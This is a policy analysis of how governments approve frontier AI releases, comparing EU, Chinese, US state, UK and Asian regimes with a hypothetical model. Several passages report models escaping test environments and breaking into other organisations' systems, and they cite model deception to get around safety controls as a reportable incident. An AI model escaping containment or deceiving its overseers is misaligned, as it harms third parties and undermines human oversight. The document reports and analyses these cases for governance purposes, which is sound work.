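# Permanent approval of frontier AI model releases: existing powers, stopgaps and possible designs

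## What it means to approve a model release

Release approval means that a company may not make a new artificial intelligence (AI) model available to others until a public authority agrees. Medicines are regulated this way, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) points to similar permissions in air travel, power generation and banking. Few governments have anything comparable for AI. Their instruments range from a duty to publish a document on release day to emergency orders that cut off access to a model, and people tend to call all of them "licensing" in public debate. The quickest way to tell these instruments apart is by what happens when the authority does nothing.

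### How a model reaches the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, which makes its dangers hard to list in advance. Lawmakers want a measurable criterion, so they often fall back on the amount of computation used in training. New York's RAISE Act, a state law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Legal 500's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

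In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer's staff then use the model internally, perhaps long before outsiders hear of it. Next, the developer may give trusted partners early access. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic let a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and government users test a model from its Mythos line, and in June it released Fable 5, a public version with added guardrails (Mondaq, *License To Model*). Its rival OpenAI has a similar partner programme for its cybersecurity model (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

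General release follows, often as a hosted service, in which the weights stay on computers that the developer controls and customers send in requests. Some developers instead publish the weights of what is then called an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

Here, a model's release begins when anyone outside the developer, including a partner, first gets access. The definition matters because rules count days from different moments. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 US order on voluntary government testing, provides for government access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The public launch may come weeks after the release to partners.

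Developers also update their models every few weeks or months after release, and these updates differ in what they change. More training changes the weights and may add abilities. New tools leave the weights alone but let the model browse the web, run code or direct other copies of itself. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) counts this surrounding software, or scaffolding, among the changes that can alter a system's risk. Other updates change only the safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can obtain. If a developer loosens one filter, the model may do things it previously refused, even without retraining. Under Anthropic's (2026) regulatory proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, materially weaker safeguards would be reason enough for a new public report.

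### Six powers, from publication to licence

The powers a government might hold over a release form a rough scale, weakest at the top.

| Power | What the developer must do | What the authority can do | If the authority is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | Publish set documents by release day | Penalise missing or false documents | Release goes ahead |
| Notification | Tell the authority about the model or the release | Ask questions, prepare, warn others | Release goes ahead |
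| Testing without a veto | Hand over the model for examination | Test it, report findings, advise | Release goes ahead |
| Waiting period | File, then wait a fixed number of days | Object before time runs out | Release becomes lawful on expiry |
| Approval of each release | Test, submit the results, wait for a decision | Approve, attach conditions or refuse | Release stays unlawful |
| Developer licence | Qualify as a company, and stay qualified | Refuse, suspend or withdraw the licence | No licence, no covered activity |

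A hypothetical developer wants to release a model called Larch on March 1. In January, the company's own testers find that Larch can break into hospital networks if a user gets around its refusals. The company adds a filter, believes this is enough, and wants to keep the release date.

Under a publication duty, the company posts a report on March 1 describing the tests and the filter, and opens the service the same morning. Officials read the report when everybody else does. They can take action against the company if the report is missing or false, but they cannot hold Larch back if they find the filter weak. California's SB 53 is roughly this kind of law. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that a developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

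Under notification, the company writes to the authority in early February. Officials then have a few weeks in which they can only ask about the filter or alert hospitals. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 was a federal version of this. It required developers of certain models to report test results to the government but did not require approval, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

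Testing without a veto lets officials examine Larch itself but not block its release. If the government's testers defeat the filter in two days and tell the company, the company may repair the filter or dispute the finding, and it may release Larch on March 1 either way. The authority would have learned about the weakness and might be able to embarrass the company. Anthropic says that it already voluntarily submits its systems for this kind of testing to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI has proposed a federal evaluator that also could not block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats that limit as the central question about the plan.

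A waiting period adds a deadline for the government to object. If the company files on January 30 and the law gives the authority 30 days, Larch may be released if no objection arrives by March 1. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues for a maximum period with release by default when it ends, and would require the government to name its legal authority if it wants to restrict the model for longer. She would also limit officials to five outcomes, each with written reasons: letting the model proceed, attaching conditions, allowing a limited deployment, imposing a bounded delay for more evidence, or restricting the model under an identified power. Larch, with its broken filter, would presumably get a delay or a limited deployment. But an office with too few testers could miss the deadline and let Larch through by default.

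When each release needs approval, the company cannot release Larch until officials say yes, whereas under the weaker powers it could go ahead if they said nothing. The company bears the cost of any delay. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as requiring tests and then using the data from them to decide whether the firm may proceed. Firms take the testing rules seriously because inadequate tests could lead to a refusal. The regulator also tends to set a higher bar for launch than the firm would, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the cost to this testing and relatively little to the official decision. Larch's developer would have to show that the filter holds, whereas under the weaker powers it only had to believe so.

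A licence applies to the company, which must satisfy the authority about its security, staff and risk management before it may train or release models of Larch's class. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites Senate testimony in favour of licensing from Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, who heads the research institute RAND. It also cites a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley that would make a licence conditional on pre-deployment testing and incident reporting, among other things. Anderljung and colleagues suggest licences for development as well as deployment, because thieves can take a model, or insiders can leak it, before its release.

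A licence is the strongest power because withdrawing it can stop everything the company does with such models. It may nonetheless be loose about any single release. Once licensed, Larch's developer could go ahead on March 1 without another decision, unless the licence also requires approval model by model. (The vocabulary is a nuisance here. What Anderljung and colleagues call a deployment licence, required for each new model, is approval of each release in the terms used above.)

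Now suppose that Larch comes out and that in April the company relaxes the filter because customers complain about too many refusals. The weights are the same as in March. None of the six powers applies again unless the rules treat the change as a new release. If they don't, even a careful approval will have been based on the stricter filter, which is no longer in use.

Some proposals do not fit neatly on the scale. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review published reports and outside evaluations, and one set of options would let it seek fines, bans on further deployments until the developer corrects a violation, or in extreme cases limits on a model already in use. The Institute for Security and Technology likens this to aviation regulation, with a government able to block or reverse deployments that fail. Those options would let the agency intervene, but unlike a standing approval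 process, they would not require its consent before each release, so a model would go out if the agency did nothing.

### Standing process, interim order or voluntary commitment

Strength is only half of the matter. A government can exercise the same power under permanent rules or make it up as it goes along, and a developer can submit to review because the law obliges it or because it has promised to. Four tests, which draw largely on De Mooy's questions, separate these cases:

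- Legal basis. Does a law give this authority power over model releases, and oblige the developer to comply?
- Published criteria. Could a developer work out, before training ends, whether the rules cover its model and what would count against it?
- Deadline. Must the authority decide by a certain day, and do the rules settle what follows if it doesn't?
- Appeal. Does the developer get written reasons, and can it take them to somebody other than the officials who decided?

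A real standing process passes all four tests. An interim order has a legal basis, but it usually comes from a statute that legislators wrote for another purpose. The usual example is the export-control directive of June 12, 2026, in which the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. De Mooy objects that customers lost a critical supplier when there were no published criteria and no defined path to reinstatement. Under a similar order, Larch would receive a letter two days after launch and have to guess what might get the order lifted.

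A voluntary commitment lacks the legal basis that approval requires. A company can publish criteria and deadlines as clear as any regulator's and still abandon them. Suppose Larch's developer promises outside testers a month with the model, but gives them only five days after a competitor announces a launch. The developer has broken its promise, but doing so is not in itself illegal.

The harder case is a voluntary arrangement that developers do not feel free to refuse. By its own terms, Executive Order 14409 authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, and a White House official told CNBC, in a report that ChinaTechNews republished, that the White House does not approve releases. Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system whose framework the administration had still not published by mid-October. De Mooy thinks that developers probably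 comply because resisting would hurt them more. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a shift towards "ad hoc government control". If they are right, developers face something close to a veto, without the protections that a statute could provide.

### The case for and against review before release

The case for acting before release is that some harms cannot be undone. Punishing a developer or recalling a model comes too late if someone has already used the model to help build a biological weapon, and a recall cannot retrieve open weights that people have downloaded. Anthropic, a developer with a stake in how such rules turn out, focuses its framework on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems and automated research because it considers harm in those areas potentially "severe, difficult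 to reverse". The argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose release is irreversible. A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did in June, so for hosted models the case rests on the damage users do in the first hours or weeks.

The first drawback is delay. Until Larch is approved, hospitals cannot use it to find security holes in their own networks, and a developer that updates its models monthly could spend much of the year waiting for approval. Drug regulators face the same trade-off, but drugs change far less often.

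An approval authority can also make mistakes, either by approving a dangerous model and lending it official credibility or by holding back a harmless one. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug reviewers know many of the injuries they are looking for, such as liver damage, and have established ways to estimate the risk. Testers of frontier models mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Bank regulators had the same problem before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in testing than in use. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions that make approval work for drugs may not exist yet for AI, but they do not rule approval out.

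The third objection is political. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that technical decisions inevitably turn political once release needs the government's permission. The Cato Institute expects officials to punish companies they dislike, and considers this especially dangerous for a product that people use to express themselves. The worry is serious, but it is a weaker argument against a statute because the US government restricted models in the summer of 2026 without any approval law. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would at least let companies hold officials to those criteria. Anthropic's framework goes further by including an option under which the agency could not impose anything itself and would have to sue.

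Governments can also take a position between requiring approval and leaving developers alone. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report on carrying out California's law, describes a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, and governments that wait may leave the public exposed. It favours making companies disclose how they manage risk and giving public bodies the means to check, so that later laws rest on better evidence. The drawback is that models are released while that evidence is still being gathered. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much of the possible harm is irreversible, and on whether reviewers with a few weeks and a copy of the model could have foreseen it.

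## What current laws require before a release

No law now in force in the European Union, China, the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan or India makes a developer wait for an official judgement on catastrophic risk before releasing a frontier model. China comes closest in form, because a company must complete a filing, which officials can withhold, before it offers a generative AI service to the public. However, the tests behind the filing mostly concern what a chatbot may tell its users. The European Union has far stronger powers over dangerous capabilities but leaves the release decision to the developer. California requires documents from developers, and New York will do so from January 2027. The United Kingdom has skilled testers, but they have no legal powers.

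### European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places models on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It imposes its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold, so the class includes models some way below the frontier.

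Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the current text of the Act's notification procedure, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for this class or learning that its model will meet it. The deadline can fall long before release. Developers plan large training runs months ahead and, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, can therefore know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. A developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. These procedures determine which rules apply to the model but give the Commission no say over the launch date.

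The Act states the main duties briefly: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The detail is in a Code of Practice written by independent experts, which the European Commission describes as voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must prove compliance some other way. The list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

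That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets the dates. Suppose the developer of Larch, the hypothetical model due out on March 1, has signed the Code and learns the previous June that its training run will cross the threshold.

- Within two weeks, still in June or early July, the company notifies the Commission.
- Within four weeks of that notification, and in any case at least two weeks before launch, it confirms a safety framework describing how it will manage systemic risks. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
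- Before March 1 it completes a full risk assessment.
- By March 1 it gives the AI Office a Model Report with the results.

The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly supplies an interim version. The interim version must give the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the test results. Larch could therefore be on sale for three weeks before an official sees the evidence that its filter works.

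The report must still justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable, with safety margins, and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. For each relevant evaluation, the company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and a rough account of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. An approval authority would want much the same information, but earlier.

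The developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. Under the process set out by Samwald and colleagues, it must write its own acceptance criteria, apply them, and, if the model falls short, add safeguards and start again. Its framework must also describe whether, and by what process, government input affects the decision to proceed. A developer could presumably comply by writing that it has no such process.

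Model updates follow the same pattern. When a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier justification, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. Loosening Larch's filter in April would probably qualify, since the case for releasing Larch rested on that filter. But the company has up to five business days after confirming the updated report to send it to the AI Office, and users may already have the looser version by then. A company must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

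#### The Commission's powers after release

Until August 2, 2026, the Commission could do little if a company ignored these duties. It now has four powers of increasing severity.

The European Commission can demand documents under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model when the developer's documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The AI Office must first consult the board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code. The article does not require an evaluation of each new model.

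Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer offers to fix the problem during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

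The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and let it reply before deciding, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Enforcement starts later for models that predate August 2025. It begins in August 2027 for those models, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority.

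The European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. In late August it sent its first binding requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides into two groups. The first group concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks.

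The Commission asked more questions in the autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information. The cases may be legally difficult, because the Act exempts some research activities and the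 escapes happened during testing.

Staff and equipment limit what the Commission can do with its powers. The AI Office was due to gain 38 people as enforcement began, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Until those are ready, it depends on outside experts or on testing through the developer's own service.

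For a hosted model, the threat of a recall can partly substitute for an approval requirement. A company that expects the Commission to pull its product within weeks has good reason to settle doubts beforehand, and because notification comes early, the AI Office has months in which to raise them. Article 93 also allows the Commission to restrict a model's "making available", which might cover a model not yet on sale, though nobody has tried this. But the Commission would have to gather evidence and act first, and the developer is free to launch unless it does. The threat is much weaker for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. On the scale of powers in the previous section, the EU combines notification with testing at officials' discretion and a strong power to intervene after release.

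### China

By contrast, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing before release from any provider whose public service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the public. The provider applies through its local cyberspace office, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes the services that have completed the process. Although the process is officially a filing, it works much more like a permit, because a provider that cannot complete it may not lawfully open its service to the public.

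The system grew out of rules for online content. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey for the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), traces it to 2022 regulations on recommendation algorithms, such as those that rank news feeds, short videos and search results. Those regulations already required filings and security assessments from services able to shape public opinion. Rules on synthetic text, voices and images extended the filing duty in January 2023, and the Interim Measures brought generative AI into the system later that year.

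MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 generative AI services with completed national filings by the end of 2025, including 446 from that year. Another 435 applications that only call an already filed model had completed a lighter local registration. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* adds 48 national filings for January and February 2026, and a later Digital Policy Alert notice adds 72 for March and April, bringing the national total to 868. Nobody publishes the number of refusals or abandoned applications, so the pass rate is unknown.

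The 2022 algorithm rules give officials 30 working days to register a complete algorithm filing, and require them to give reasons if the papers are incomplete. The Interim Measures set no deadline of their own for the fuller review that a chatbot goes through, so its timing is less clear. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that his company had failed at its first attempt, for reasons that weren't very clear to it, and that the whole process had taken months. This is a single anonymous account from the early days of these reviews, but it suggests that reviewers have real discretion and that companies can't always predict the outcome from a published standard.

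#### What the filing tests

A technical document known as TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, tells providers how to carry out the assessment. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since followed it. TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. The tests are concrete:

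- The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Reviewers who check answers by hand draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- A separate bank holds at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of those it gets.
- Another 500 or more questions test for excessive caution, for example on Chinese history or politics. The model may refuse no more than 5%.
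- For training data, reviewers sample at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must pass.

This has strengths as a design for an approval test. Developers can run the tests themselves before applying, the pass marks are numerical, and the third question bank discourages them from trying to pass with a model that refuses everything. Few proposals for frontier review are as specific.

The tests check single answers to questions, which is the wrong measure for catastrophic risk. They do not show whether a model can find and exploit unknown security holes over several hours, help an expert past a hard step in making a pathogen, or evade its developer's control. TC260-003 does tell providers, in a general passage, to watch for long-term risks such as deception of humans and self-replication, and to pay particular attention to malicious software and to biological and chemical weapons. But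 it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers and does not require providers to report what they find. The pass marks of 90% and 95% also suit offensive remarks better than weapons. Failing to refuse one request in twenty is tolerable for political jokes, but it makes the safeguard useless against an attacker seeking instructions that could kill thousands, because the attacker can ask again.

If Larch were submitted for approval in China, officials would probably find out whether it gives acceptable answers about Chinese history, but they might never learn that it can break into hospital networks. The Chinese system cleared more than one service per calendar day in 2025. At that pace, even with the work spread over many local offices, reviewers probably could not have spent weeks testing each one for dangerous abilities.

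The filing requirement also applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so a laboratory can run a powerful model internally, or offer it only to customers abroad, without filing. The Measures do not specifically address the publication of model weights. The requirement comes too late for several of the dangers that worry advocates of release approval, or does not apply to them.

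The rules leave a similar gap for updates. Under the algorithm rules, a provider must report changes to its filed information within ten working days of making them. Under TC260-003, the provider itself repeats the security assessment after an "important" update. Neither text requires a new filing before an update is released, so an official decision on the first version can cover a model that has since changed a good deal.

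China's regulators also act after release. The July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, carries a headline about a Cyberspace Administration campaign that had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over six million items of unlawful information. According to another headline, China's planning agency promised to speed up work on a general AI law. Such a law could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the existing filing system, a much smaller step than any Western government would have to take. The current system shows that a state can make hundreds of services wait for official clearance while its industry keeps releasing models. These figures don't show how long the wait would be if the review looked for catastrophic risk.

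### California and New York

The United States has no federal statute on model releases, and the bills that would require evaluations before deployment have not passed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, adds Connecticut, whose narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. He also notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

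California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. Their transparency report on each new or substantially modified model must cover its capabilities, limits and safety assessment results.

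After release, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents can include the theft of a model's weights, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and give the office in writing. Unusually, these summaries give the state some information about a model before any release, which China's filing does not.

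California cannot stop a launch under this law. Its Attorney General can go to court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The EU's limit for a company of that size would be about fifteen times as high, and the gap grows with revenue.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its latest models without risk assessments that it had committed to publish, including for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the accusation as a possible breach of SB 53 in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The models were already out when the dispute began. Officials can punish a company for a missing document after a release, but nobody was required to check for it beforehand.

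California Attorney General Rob Bonta has since sued OpenAI, though over its testing. The November lawsuit concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. These are claims under general law, which a state could also bring against a chemical plant. The Attorney General's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), refers to "unsafe experiments". OpenAI has called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. A court might eventually order OpenAI to change how it tests models, but only after a lawsuit, and a decision about one company's past conduct gives other developers little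 guidance about their next release.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties starting January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter limit than California's ordinary one. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

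The version of the act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the prohibition was removed. That clause would have made some releases illegal, but it would not have created an approval process, because developers would have assessed the risk themselves and courts could have judged them only afterward. Under the act as it now stands, a developer meets its main duty before release by publishing an honest report about the model, even if the model is dangerous.

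### United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, has one of the most experienced teams of model testers in any government, but it lacks the legal powers that the EU has on paper. No statute entitles it to see a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it can publish or withhold its findings by agreement with them.

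The UK's voluntary arrangement has worked better than one might expect. Before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, the Commission met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview but did not get access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The British institute was the only European authority that had tested the model directly. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to one of its cybersecurity models without being asked. Expertise and good relations had thus given the UK access that the EU had not yet obtained through regulation. Since August, the Commission has been able to require access and fine companies that refuse. The British institute still has neither power, and an arrangement that rests on goodwill is likely to fail when a developer has something to lose from a test.

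In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the UK government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. No act imposing such requirements is in force. Existing law on data protection, consumer safety and online harms covers some uses of AI but does not require anyone to submit a frontier model before release.

### South Korea, Japan and India

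South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers whose training runs reach 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by government decree, must identify and reduce risks over the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but developers do not need its consent to release a model. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised at the outset to hold back on fines for at least a year.

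Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 obliges companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses and issue guidance. It sets no penalties and does not require companies to follow any procedure before releasing a model.

On March 1, 2024, India's technology ministry advised platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Start-ups and investors protested, and a minister explained that the advice was aimed at large platforms. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept a duty to label such models. The original advisory had no published test for what counted as unreliable and no deadline for an answer, and its legal basis was doubtful. National guidelines issued in November 2025 relied on existing laws and voluntary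 measures. Officials never had time to run the approval process, so the episode is weak evidence of whether approval can work, but it shows how quickly a requirement can collapse when officials have not decided what they will test or when they will answer.

### The four tests applied

China passes the first of the four tests for a standing process by having a legal basis for power over releases, but it has no firm deadline for the full review and no real criteria for catastrophic risk. The EU does best on appeal, at least for fines, and has no deadline because it makes no decision before launch. Most of the other gaps also exist because the law doesn't require officials to approve or reject a release.

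| Jurisdiction | Legal basis for power over a release | Published criteria | Deadline for the authority | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Partial: can restrict, withdraw or recall, but release needs no consent | Compute threshold and Code of Practice; developers set their own limits for acceptable risk | None before release | Hearing before a fine; Court of Justice can change or cancel it |
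| China | Yes, for public services in mainland China | Detailed for content; almost nothing for catastrophic risk | 30 working days for algorithm filings; none in the Interim Measures for the full review | General administrative law only |
| California | No: penalties for missing or false documents and unreported incidents | Clear on who must report; developers set their own risk limits | None, as there is no release decision | Penalties go through the courts |
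| New York (from January 2027) | No: similar duties to California's | Similar to California's | None, as there is no release decision | Penalties open to challenge in court |
| United Kingdom | No: testing depends on the developer's consent | None in statute | None | No decision to appeal |
| South Korea | No: duties to manage risk and report to the ministry | Compute threshold | None before release | General law on orders and fines |
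| Japan | No: investigation and guidance | None for releases | None | No binding decision to appeal |
| India | No: the ministry dropped its permission requirement in March 2024 | None for releases | None | No decision to appeal |

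## Why most governments have no standing power to approve releases

No US agency can make developers wait for approval, because Congress has never passed a law granting that power and recent court decisions make it hard to find it in an older statute. Legislators in the EU and Britain, which have no First Amendment, also left the release decision to developers, so American law can't explain why governments elsewhere lack the power. The reasons are mostly political, and the legal obstacles mainly limit what a US president can do without Congress.

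### Authority has to come from Congress

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the Supreme Court now reads those grants strictly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act to justify a plan to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. Under what is known as the major questions doctrine, the Court held that a decision of such economic and political weight needed clear authorisation from Congress, and that the phrase was too vague to provide it.

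*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) took away another source of flexibility for agencies. For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. They must now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

Suppose the Commerce Department claimed that an existing law let it delay the release of Larch, the hypothetical model, until the department's testers were satisfied. The developer would sue. The judge would not have to accept the department's reading of the law, and would probably look for wording that plainly covers approving AI models. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, has no doubt that approval rules would raise a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024.

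The existing agencies look like weak candidates for approving releases. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can set technical standards but cannot enforce them or fine anyone. Medicines and aviation regulators can regulate AI inside a medical device or an aircraft, but have no general authority over what a model can do.

That leaves the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. President Biden's 2023 order used it to compel companies to share safety test results before release (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing*, 2026). The Act lets a president put defence contracts first, allocate scarce materials and demand information. Mark thinks the information power might cover reports on large training runs, but not a ban on release. The power to allocate scarce materials also fits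 model weights poorly, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. Nobody challenged the 2023 order in court before President Trump rescinded it, so it remains unsettled how far the Act reaches.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) likewise concludes that Trump's June 2026 order invoked no statute that could have supported mandatory licensing, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt to impose it. The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic ten days later did rest on a statute, but one written for export controls.

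This explains why presidents rely on voluntary frameworks and borrowed powers, but not why Congress hasn't acted. Congress could satisfy both decisions by passing a statute that names an agency, defines the models and explicitly allows the agency to refuse permission. It would also have to give the agency what the courts call an intelligible principle to guide it, but that requirement has rarely been hard to meet.

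### Would approval be censorship?

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and US courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers take the test from this case to be whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. In 1979, however, a district judge blocked a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another paper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the judge was right.

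The Center for Data Innovation bases its objection to approval on this tradition. It argues that AI models are far more like software, publishing or speech than like drugs, and that American law deals with harmful publications through liability after they appear.

Whether the tradition applies depends on which parts of an AI system count as speech, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on that. The code engineers write to train a model has the strongest claim to count as speech, because people read and discuss it. In 1999, a federal appeals court protected an encryption program's source code on roughly that ground in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, though it later withdrew the opinion. Weights have a weaker claim, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. Mark compares them to machine-readable code that only tells a computer what to do.

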